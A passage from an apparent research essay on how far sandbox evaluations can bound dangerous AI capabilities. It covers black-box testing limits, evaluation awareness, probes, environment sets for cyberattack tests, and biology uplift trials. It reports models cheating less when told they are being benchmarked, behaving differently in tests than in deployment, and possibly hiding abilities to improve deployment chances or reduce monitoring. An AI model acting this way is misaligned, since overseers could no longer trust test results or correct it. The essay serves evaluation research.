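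There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit inputs, however, so 2,001 failures is a rate of roughly two per billion. Someone who sent the faulty model a million random inputs would have about a 0.2% chance of seeing any failures. If the evaluator had drawn her 137 million queries at random and seen no failures, she could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 22 inputs per billion fail, which is an excellent result for an average rate. The theorem means that she can't use black-box tests to certify that a model never gives dangerous help. It is a problem for estimating average rates only if deployment inputs cluster on the failures, as they might once attackers had found one and shared it.

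Both sets of theorems also cover all possible models, and a narrower class can be much easier to test. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, each of which computes whether a chosen subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random queries would miss an error less than one time in a thousand. If real models belonged to some class like this, clean test results would be strong evidence. Nobody has shown that they do, but Srivastava says the bounds don't imply that typical trained models have hidden conditions.

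### Missing inputs and withheld ability

A real model might have such a condition simply because the tests never included the right input. The hypothetical model that needed a skilled operator was not concealing its ability. Its evaluators could have found the ability by widening the tests, whether or not the model could detect that it was being tested.

A model might also receive an input that could elicit the ability, but recognise the situation as a test and hold back. A wider range of tests won't reveal the ability if the model recognises the new ones too. The evaluator would need to train the model to stop holding back, use tests it can't recognise, or get evidence from its internals.

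She can partly separate these explanations by adding the missing resource. If the model then succeeds, coverage was the problem. If it still fails, it may lack the ability or may be withholding it, and she can't determine which from the test outputs alone.

### Why a safe test looks different

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes the hidden condition plausible when a model withholds ability. The condition "this is not a test" is, almost by definition, rare in tests and common in deployment. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, calls the cues that give a test away "regime leakage". They include the structure of prompts, the available tools and whether the system keeps memory between sessions. Running more tests, or harder ones, doesn't remove these cues.

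Evaluators can remove some differences between tests and deployment, but one is hard to remove. A test of an untrusted model has to limit the harm it can do, while a useful deployment has to give it some power over the outside world. A capable model could look for signs of that power to tell whether it is being tested. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the same problem affects measurements of awareness, since nobody can observe an untrusted model in deployment without deploying it.

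The argument is strongest for agents that act through tools. A model that only writes replies has no such power in either setting, and models rarely recognised the replayed chats in OpenAI's deployment simulation as tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since warned that a model can notice even a replay of real conversations if the simulated tool responses are inconsistent.

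Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far awareness could shift a result. Let I be the mutual information between everything the model observes and whether it is in a test. This is zero if tests and deployment look exactly alike, and about 0.69 if the model can always tell them apart and meets both equally often. For a loss between 0 and 1, the difference in average loss between test and deployment is at most

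√(2I)

To guarantee a difference of no more than 2 percentage points, the value of I would have to be at most 0.0002. A model that could guess its situation correctly slightly more than 51% of the time would exceed that. The proof also assumes an action is equally harmful in testing and deployment, so it covers changes in what the model does but not differences in defenders or tools that change what the same action achieves.

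### How often models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. They report AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in all three families of closed models. A score of 0.76 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.31 between the two kinds of transcript. If a model could separate its own inputs that well, Santos-Grueiro's limit would be no better than 31 percentage points.

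Li and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds on spontaneous awareness, since a model that can't tell it is being tested when asked is unlikely to notice unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. They also found that scores depended strongly on which model wrote the real transcripts, enough to reorder a ranking, so small differences between models may not mean much.

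*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model afterwards whether it was being tested doesn't show whether it noticed at the time. The newest figures on unprompted awareness come from a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, described by Infobae. They compared the written reasoning of six models in a test of whether an agent respects warnings and in similar situations from records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

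A model can recognize a test without saying so in its written reasoning. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic read models' internal activations and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems in one coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive actions, but in under 1% of real conversations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a later Anthropic measure that counts only transcripts in which such signs connect to a choice the model makes. On that measure, Claude Mythos 5.2 reached 43%, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

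Developers may find evaluation awareness hard to train away. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, found that internal signs of awareness grow with model size across 15 models. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on FAR.AI's site, describes a small training run in which awareness rose even though the researchers had first removed every example that showed it.

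### What recognition does to results

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. According to cheema, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

The direction varies in the cases researchers have examined. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut its cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative because it came from a couple of days' work, but it is what one would expect from a model that behaves better when watched.

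Hsu and Arnesen found the reverse. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, though the test and real cases were only approximately matched. They attribute the gap to the models misjudging the purpose of the test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs in which they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% of runs in which they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern in the open model Qwen3-32B, which complied with requests far more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability than as a test of its limits.

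Experiments that edit a model's reasoning have also produced conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

None of these experiments measured whether a model withholds a dangerous ability. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report treats this as possible, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model might underperform because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or for a misaligned reason, such as improving its chances of deployment or reducing the monitoring it faces. The evidence so far shows that many models can supply the hidden condition, but there is much less evidence that they use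 it to hide what they can do.

Vishwarupe and colleagues ask which claims still hold if a model behaves differently in tests and deployment. They first prove that an average over both settings can't reveal the difference. A model that scores 1 in tests and 0 in deployment has the same average as one that scores one half in each. The claim that a model can do something still holds for the test conditions. An upper limit holds if the evaluator knows that the test raised the rate, which is the dominance assumption of the second position. But a test rate below some threshold doesn't rule out a deployment rate above it. In their invented example, a test finds a bad behaviour in 5% of runs and the developer's threshold is 10%. If the model's awareness of being tested lowered the result by 20 points, the deployment rate is 25%.

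### Limiting what a model can distinguish

A model that can't tell tests from deployment can't act on a hidden condition that depends on recognising tests, so a limit on how well it can tell them apart would restore a bound. Suppose the best possible classifier, shown equal numbers of test and deployment interactions, labels 55% of them correctly. Then the rate of any behaviour can differ between the two settings by at most 2 × 55% − 100% = 10 percentage points. An upper limit of 2% on the test rate would give an upper limit of 12% on the deployment rate. A total variation set of radius 0.1 gives the same result, but here the evaluator would have measured the radius instead of assuming it.

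*Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* proposes a way to get such a measurement without deploying the untrusted model. Trusted people, helped by AI, explore environments that stand in for the test and for deployment, and try to work out which one they are in. The deployment stand-in has real tools, a real computing cluster and real internet access. Researchers then fine-tune the model under test to classify the people's transcripts, which uses its ability to detect faint cues in text without letting it act. If neither the people nor the classifier can tell the environments apart, a model of roughly expert human ability probably can't either.

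Some differences between people and models make the result more cautious. For instance, people notice how long a reply takes and may know facts from after the model's training. The authors see exploration as the main gap, because a model might use faint cues to decide what to investigate next, while the classifier sees only what the people chose to look at. The method is expensive, and the authors don't expect it to work for systems well beyond human ability. They also stress that passing it wouldn't rule out a model that is scheming in some other way.

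A commenter on the post objects that a model waiting for one chance to do harm could ignore every case that might be a test and act only in the one deployment, out of a billion, that would be hardest to fake, and that no feasible number of tests would resemble that deployment. This is a strong objection to the claim that a model will never act on its own against its developer. It matters less for the average success rate of people misusing a model, because one case in a billion barely changes the average.

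An easier step is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic rewrote the scenarios in its automated auditing tool and added a classifier that checks their realism, and both changes lowered how often ten models recognized they were being tested. This makes the results more believable, but a low measured rate does not put an upper bound on what a model could notice if it tried.

### Evidence from inside the model

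All the impossibility results above assume that the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs. Srivastava also considers a probe, a classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether the hidden condition holds. Suppose the probe flags 90% of the inputs where the condition holds and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If it flags 18% of a sample of deployment inputs, the condition holds in about (18% − 10%)/(90% − 10%) = 10% of them. The evaluator learns this without waiting for a dangerous output.

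Srivastava also states how many samples would be enough to estimate the deployment risk itself, but the proof's formula for the model's success rate when the condition holds is wrong even with unlimited data. For the probe just described, a condition that holds in a tenth of deployment inputs, and a model that succeeds exactly when the condition holds, the formula gives about 56%, but the true rate is 100%. The method also needs a sample of deployment inputs, which an evaluator may not have before release. It also needs the probe's error rates, which she can measure only on inputs where she already knows whether the condition holds.

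Researchers can get such inputs by building the condition into a model themselves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a team trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. The team then adjusted the model's internal activations to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. This shows that an evaluator can sometimes switch off a hidden condition without finding an input that does so, though a condition that arose by itself might not respond the same way.

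Santos-Grueiro tried to remove the condition by training. A probe learned to identify which situation the model was in from the model's last layer, and the model learned to defeat the probe while still doing its task. The experiments used two open models in which the researcher had planted faults, such as agreeing with a false claim when the prompt suggested the user believed it. The training often suppressed the faults, but the probe's accuracy did not reliably track the model's behaviour. In one model, the false agreement continued after the probe's accuracy had fallen to chance, and stopped only under about twice as much training pressure. In another case, a planted trigger for insecure code stopped working although the probe could still tell the situations apart. Whether or not a probe finds signs of test recognition, an evaluator therefore still has to measure whether the model behaves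 differently in the two settings.

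## Which environments belong in the set

The impossibility results in the fourth position assume that deployment can differ from testing in any way. An evaluator who declares a set of environments rules out some of those differences, and the bound holds only if the evaluator was right to exclude them. Two evaluators with identical test results can report very different worst-case rates if only one allows for attackers with a stolen password. Someone who accepts the mathematics of the first position may still reject a bound because they think the set is too small, or call it alarmist because they think the set is too large.

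### Four ways to draw the boundary

The simplest method is to include every distribution within a fixed distance, or radius, of the test distribution, which forms a ball around it, as in the formulas under the first position. The evaluator needs no theory of what might change and has to choose only the radius, but few experts could help her choose it. Someone who investigates break-ins may know how often intruders start with a working password, but he has no reason to prefer a chi-squared radius of 1 to a radius of 3. Most of these balls also exclude every environment that the tests never included, however large the radius.

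She can instead name the features that might differ and give each one a range. The set might include budgets of up to a billion tokens, networks with and without security staff, and attackers with and without a human partner. Different people can then judge different ranges, so someone who knows what criminals spend on an attack doesn't also have to know how companies monitor their networks. The set leaves out any feature that nobody named, such as the insider who read out login codes in the example under the second position. It can also be too large, because separate ranges allow combinations that never occur.

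Scenarios written by experts avoid most impossible combinations, because the writer has to explain how the attacker gets from each step to the next. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a test of models' hacking skills, builds its scenarios from attack trees, which are diagrams of what each step of an attack requires before it can begin. But experts mostly know how people attack, and a list of known attacks leaves out any route that a model finds for itself.

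The last method is to state what cannot change and let everything else vary. *ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026), a system for testing automated defenders, divides each environment into a fixed region and a free region. The fixed region holds what the records of a real attack campaign require, such as a particular family of operating systems. The free region holds what the records leave open, such as the network's layout, its logging software and how recently it was updated. For example, a ransomware campaign that depends on Windows domain services needs a Windows network, but the victim could use any of several logging systems.

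This approach can generate many environments from one campaign, but it leaves out attacks that don't need the supposedly fixed part. It also depends on an analyst's judgement, because public records of attacks rarely give the exact software version, and the analyst has to choose one before the environment can run.

The methods work best together. The evaluator can use structural assumptions to identify which features she can hold constant, get ranges and plausible combinations for the rest from experts, and add a small ball to allow for mistakes in the list.

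### How far one feature can move a result

An evaluator can direct her effort better if she knows which features matter. The token budget is one such feature for network attacks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Folkerts and colleagues in which scores on cybersecurity tests rose log-linearly with the number of tokens, up to 50 million, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same amount to the score. If going from 500,000 tokens to 5 million adds ten percentage points, going from 5 million to 50 million adds about ten more.

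Scores can't keep rising with the token budget, because none can exceed 100%, but these results don't show where the range of budgets should end. Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones near 100 million tokens. At the rate AISI paid for full-length runs, a billion tokens would cost about $850. A criminal with a valuable target could afford that, so the upper end has to come from a judgement about how much attackers could spend.

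Tools can matter too, even ordinary ones. Kirgis and colleagues report that researchers at Transluce, an AI evaluation group, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing Python packages missing from the standard setup. In another case, improvements to the supporting software raised leading models' performance on a set of programming tasks by as much as 20%.

What the attacker already knows can make a larger difference. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications and 8 company-like networks containing 156 machines. At the hardest level, the model gets only a web address or the address of a machine. At easier levels, it also gets the location of the vulnerable pages or the layout of the network, and then the kinds of flaws to look for. More concrete hints raised the success rate of the best system,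 GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, from 16.1% to 33.0% on the web tasks and from 31.7% to 46.3% on the network tasks. Few real attackers would have such accurate hints, but one who had bought information from an insider might come close.

Other changes have little effect on average. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. They made tools fail with probability 0.2 and, in separate runs, changed the names and formats that the tools used. Most models did nearly as well as before, but many were more sensitive to a rewording of their instructions that kept the meaning.

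These results suggest that an evaluator does not need to vary every date format, but they are less reassuring about dangerous capabilities. The robustness score is the model's accuracy after the change divided by its accuracy before, capped at 1, so a change that helped the model would score the same as one that made no difference. An evaluator testing for dangerous capabilities needs to find the changes that help the model.

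### Defenders who respond

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on the same networks with and without AI defenders. They tried a single defender at a bottleneck, a separate defender on every machine, and one defender with full control of the network. On a 6-machine and a 30-machine network, the attacker captured every target when there were no defenders and none against the most effective arrangement. In a military intelligence scenario, it went from taking all 16 machines to taking none.

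The benefit was smaller on a company network of 13 machines, where a defender based on Claude Opus 4.6 slowed the attacker threefold and cut the number of machines it took by 45%. A smaller model noticed the attacker ten times faster on the same network, but it failed to replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 machines, as many as with no defender.

"With defenders" can therefore mean anything from complete protection to none. The sessions on the 6-machine and 30-machine networks also lasted only an hour, so an attacker with more time might do better there. Most of the researchers work for two security companies, one of which supplied the military and company scenarios, so an independent replication would be useful.

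A company might not use the strongest defender. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compares automated defenders across 134 simulated attacks, varying the attacker's strategy, the machines on the network and whether ordinary users were active. The defender that best limited harm from the attacks also caused the most harm through its own defensive actions. If a company wouldn't accept that harm, tests against that defender would understate an attacker's chances of success at that company.

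A defender's performance can also depend on the log format, even when the attack stays the same. Barbieri and colleagues recorded one simulated ransomware attack in three log formats. The attack had five malicious stages, mixed with six harmless events. A simple rule-based defender detected all five stages in every format and, in two formats, traced each to the program or machine responsible. The third format splits a program and its network connection into separate rows, and the defender traced only three stages there. A version of the defender that joined the rows traced all five. Claude Opus 4.8, tested as the defender, scored five out of five in the first two formats and one out of five in the third.

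The drop comes from one run on a tiny scripted attack, so its size means little. But the run shows how a test network with a good defender and convenient logs could make an attack look harder than it would be elsewhere. An evaluator who includes defenders in her set should specify what they can see and what they are allowed to do.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that relevant assessments probably need active defenders now that models have outgrown simpler settings. Tests with defenders cost much more to build, and their results depend on the defenders' skill. AgentCyberRange gives some idea of what tests without defenders miss. On networks with decoy machines and host defences, the models often set off the decoys and left warning signs, but they also rewrote their attacks to get past the defences.

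Evaluators usually can't save work by taking these sensitivities from other people's published results, because most reports leave out the necessary settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 reported results, mostly from general benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the reports omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When more than one organisation reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time. An evaluator comparing two such reports often couldn't tell whether the feature she cared about had caused the difference.

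### Does the sandbox represent the feature?

Even when the set includes the right features, a test may represent them badly. A network where a script blocks every tenth command is a poor substitute for one with a security team. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, June 2026) proposes a way to check what a sandbox can support. The method is mainly for robots, vehicles and industrial equipment, but it also covers AI agents that use software tools.

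Their boundary model describes a sandbox by eight components:

- the system under test
- the model of its environment
- the boundary around the experiment
- the inputs that the experimenter can vary
- the monitors that measure what happens
- the means of stepping in
- the records that reviewers can inspect later
- the risks that remain despite the controls

They also distinguish the scenarios the experimenter could run from those she did run. In The Last Ones, for example, the simulated network is the environment, and the token budget is an input AISI could vary. The environment doesn't include a security team's response, so that belongs among the remaining risks.

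An evaluator who uses a sandbox result to support a claim about deployment has to state assumptions about six things: how closely the sandbox matches deployment, which events and attackers the tests covered, what the monitors could detect, how well the sandbox contained harm, why the result should transfer, and who reviews the evidence.

Singh and colleagues then grade the evidence on fifteen dimensions. Several cover fidelity, because a sandbox can be realistic in one respect and not in another. The evaluator grades network realism by comparing recorded traffic with traffic from the target setting and checking the layout and protocols, and grades timing by comparing delays and missed deadlines. Other dimensions cover sensors, physical equipment, the realism of the attacks, and direct comparisons between sandbox and deployment results.

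Each dimension gets a grade of Strong, Moderate, Weak or Absent for a particular claim. If public evidence is too thin to grade, the evaluator marks it Unclear and treats it as Absent. The weakest-link rule then gives the claim the lowest grade among the dimensions it needs:

grade of claim = min of the grades of all necessary dimensions

One example concerns agents that do well in simulated websites and with simulated tools. The tests can provide Strong evidence on observability and reproducibility. But if nobody has tested whether permission controls would contain an agent with a real account, the grade is Absent both for containment and for the claim that the agent is safe to use with real accounts. The evaluator can still claim that the agent completed its tasks with the permissions it had in the sandbox.

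Under this rule, the claim that Mythos Preview could not take over a well-defended company network would be graded Absent, because AISI's range had no active defenders. More runs on the same range couldn't raise that grade. AISI's actual claim is about small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks, so the lack of active defenders doesn't lower its grade.

The rule is useful because it stops plentiful evidence about one feature from hiding a lack of evidence about another. But Singh and colleagues point out that it gives neither a probability of safety nor a lower bound on reliability, and that Strong grades throughout wouldn't prove a claim. The rule also ignores how small doubts add up. If a claim needs five independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%.

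Someone also has to decide which dimensions are necessary, and a developer could improve her grade by leaving out one that would lower it. Singh and colleagues require a reason for each choice, based on the threat and any applicable standards, and forbid removing a dimension because its grade is inconvenient. Critics can then at least challenge the stated reasons.

### A set for the network attack

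Suppose an evaluator wants to bound the chance that one attempt ends in full control of a small company's network. The company has automated defences. The attacker pays to use the model on the developer's servers, so he cannot retrain it. He explicitly directs the model to attack and gives it network access, as in AISI's tests. The threshold is 10%. The success rates below are invented.

| Feature | Values in the set | Who could judge the range |
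|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Up to 1 billion | People who study criminals' spending |
| Agents | One, or a team working in parallel | Engineers who build agents |
| Starting access | Control of one machine, with or without an employee's username and password | Investigators of past break-ins |
| Human help | None, or an operator who checks each command and can make phone calls | Fraud investigators |
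| Defences | Automated, with or without security staff | Companies' security teams |

Two assumptions reduce the number of combinations she has to examine. The first is that a larger budget never lowers the success rate. This is true if the model acts the same way until the smaller budget would have run out. It could fail if a model that knows it has more tokens acts more recklessly. The second is that adding security staff never helps the attacker. This is usually reasonable, although defences can go wrong, as with the defender that locked itself out.

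If both assumptions hold, the worst case has a billion-token budget and no security staff. That leaves eight combinations of the other three features.

| | Control of one machine | With an employee's login as well |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no operator | 2% | 8% |
| Team, no operator | 5% | 3% |
| One agent, operator | 1% | 12% |
| Team, operator | 3% | 4% |

Suppose she starts at 2%, in the top left corner, and changes one feature at a time. A team of agents raises the rate to 5%, an employee's login raises it to 8%, and an operator lowers it to 1%. Taken separately, the worst values are a team, a login and no operator. But together they give only 3%, because the company's software locks any account that several machines use at once.

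The attack succeeds most often, 12% of the time, when a single agent has both a login and a human operator. Without the login, the operator only slows the attack down by checking every command, but once he has an employee's username and password, he can phone the help desk, pose as the employee and get a login code reset. The evaluator who changed one feature at a time never saw a success rate above 8%, so she would have reported that the model was under the threshold.

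A test with every extra resource would also have missed the problem, because a team with both a login and an operator succeeds only 4% of the time. A red team free to leave some resources unused might find the 12% success rate, but an automated test that always used all of them wouldn't. This is a difficulty for the second position, where the harshest test is supposed to cover all the others.

Testing combinations is affordable when there are few of them. If a weaker model failed all 29 runs in each of the eight combinations, the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence that none had a success rate of 10% or more. This would take 232 runs, or about $197,000 at $850 each, plus the operators' wages. Without the two assumptions, the five features would give 32 combinations even with only two values each, and testing them would take 928 runs.

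The worst-case rate of 12% also assumes that every attacker might have both a login and an operator. If break-in records justified limiting this combination to a quarter of attempts, the worst case for the rest would be one agent with a login, at 8%. The overall figure would be

0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 8% = 9%

The model now passes, but the result depends on the limit of one quarter. The section "When deployment data can narrow the set" covers how an evaluator might estimate such a limit from data.

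### The breakdown size

A critic can object that any limit like this is arbitrary, and that a developer will pick one that lets her model pass. The same objection applies to the radius of a ball. The developer can answer it by reporting the breakdown size, which is the size of the smallest set at which the worst-case rate crosses the threshold. This calculation starts from the threshold, so she doesn't have to choose a size.

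For a test rate of 2% and a threshold of 10%, the total variation distance is simply the difference, 0.08. For the chi-squared set, it is

(0.10 − 0.02)²/(0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 0.33

The table adds the other two distances and a lower test rate. As before, these figures are for a model that always succeeds in some tested environments and always fails in the rest.

| Distance | Breakdown size at a test rate of 2% | Breakdown size at a test rate of 0.2% |
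|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.08 | 0.098 |
| Largest density ratio | 5 | 50 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.084 | 0.30 |
| Chi-squared | 0.33 | 4.8 |

Readers can use this table without first agreeing on a radius. At a test rate of 2%, a reader can accept the bound if they think no environment could be more than three times as common in deployment as in the tests, but not if they think one could be ten times as common.

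The developer still chooses which row to publish. Cutting the test rate from 2% to 0.2% makes the breakdown size about 15 times larger for chi-squared but less than a quarter larger for total variation. A developer who reported only the chi-squared row would make the result seem more robust than it is, because the chi-squared set excludes untested environments.

The total variation distance between test and deployment can be much larger than 0.08. It is at least 0.31 for the transcripts that Li and colleagues collected from tests and real use, discussed under the fourth position. For The Last Ones, it is 1, the largest possible, if every difference counts, because AISI ran every attempt on one simulated network and no real company has exactly that network.

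But if every difference counts, even renaming the fields that a tool returns produces an environment at a distance of 1 from the original test, though this change hardly affected most of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested. If the success rate depends only on certain features, such as the attacker's access and the defenders' response, then only changes in the mix of those features can alter s(Q). The evaluator can then measure the distance on those features and ignore the rest. To justify this, she needs experiments showing that the features she ignores make little difference, alone or together.

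She can also express the breakdown size as a share of attempts, which is easier for outsiders to dispute. In the worked example, if attackers have both a login and an operator in more than half of attempts, and the other attempts succeed 8% of the time, the worst-case rate exceeds 10%. Investigators could compare that share with the share they see in real break-ins.

Environments that nobody listed need a separate figure. With the limit of one quarter, the worst-case rate was 9%, one percentage point below the 10% threshold. If the model always succeeded in some unlisted environment, the rate would pass the threshold once that environment made up more than about 1.1% of attempts. A developer who reported only the margin on logins and operators, from a quarter of attempts to a half, would leave out this much smaller margin for unlisted environments.

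## How sandbox results have compared with real settings

To judge whether deployment is likely to differ from the tests by as much as the breakdown size, a reader needs cases in which somebody has measured both a test and something closer to real use. OpenAI's deployment simulation was one, but it concerned ordinary misbehaviour in chats. Comparisons for dangerous capabilities are rougher because the test and the more realistic setting usually involve different models, tasks or measures of success, so none of them gives a clean estimate of the transfer gap.

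### Biology: from written answers to laboratory work

Developers often test models' biological knowledge with the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to solve practical problems in virology experiments. It has 322 multiple-choice questions, developed with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. In the test's first published results, the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialities. Answering questions about an experiment is different from doing one, so *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from end to end.

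A model's knowledge does help novices with biology tasks that need no lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices written and coding problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Work done with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 was 4.16 times as accurate as work done using only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four test sets with expert scores, novices with models also beat experts who had worked without them.

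AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly reports that non-experts using models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone. This ratio of odds is larger than the ratio of success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54% with models, which is 2.7 times as high.

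Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested models of the same generation in a physical laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies had been small or short, like the pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them a protocol. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the assessors did not know who had used a model.

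The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

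The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect on such a rare outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, a true doubling of the odds would have produced a significant result only about 36% of the time.

Single tasks and intermediate steps are more informative because more people got that far. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just misses statistical significance (P = 0.059). The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks and estimated that access to models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

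The interval for laboratory work ends at 2.62, and the interval for written work starts at 2.63. These ratios depend heavily on how well people do without help, so the difference between them should not be read as a measured gap between written and laboratory work. Since 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, even a perfect assistant could have multiplied that rate by only 1.8. The studies also used different participants and tasks.

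Together, the two studies suggest that models help less in practice than in tests partly because people don't use all of the models' abilities and partly because the models make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them, so some of the models' ability went unused even on written problems. In the laboratory study, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for analysis. Models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

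AISI is more positive, saying that novices in its internal studies can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures for this, and the heavier users may have succeeded because they were more determined. Hong and colleagues found no relationship between model use and success in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check.

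The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because it supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require anyone to combine the steps into one project. It was harder in other ways, because participants could not get advice from other people or study outside the sessions, and the trial ended after eight weeks.

### Why the null result does not bound newer models

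Even for the models in the trial, 4 successes in 77 are compatible with a completion rate of up to about 13%. A newer model is a separate problem because it changes s(e), the success rate in each environment. The environment sets described under the first position contain different mixes of environments for one fixed model, so enlarging such a set does not account for a change of model.

Improving one weak step can greatly change the overall result. Suppose, for illustration, that people using models succeed at the three core tasks 70%, 20% and 37% of the time, and that the tasks are independent. They would complete all three about 5.2% of the time. If a newer model stopped giving wrong sequences and this raised the second rate from 20% to 60%, the completion rate would triple to about 15.5%, even with no improvement in people's hands-on skill.

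Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate worst-case risk, partly because people will get better at using models and developers will build better tools around them. No comparable trial of a 2026 model appears to have been published. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. That is consistent with the trial, because it concerns a later model and users with more training. The trial is good evidence against using a high test score to predict what novices can do, but it is weak evidence that today's models give them little help.

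### Cyber: from ranges to working systems

Cyber tests range from single puzzles to whole simulated networks, and models do worse when they have to chain many steps together. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, which test skills in isolation, but finished The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts, as did GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 37% of the time. The checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, strengthens the case that it had improved.

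AISI's ranges still lacked active defenders in July 2026, though the institute had said in May that it was working on adding active defences. Range designers also build in a chain of vulnerabilities, so there is always a route to the end. A real company's network might have no such route, or several that nobody knows about.

AISI has also tried models on a system that wasn't built as a test. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to attack a staging copy of AISI's own research platform, starting with an ordinary researcher's access. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The copy had the same detection systems as the live platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's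 activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour.

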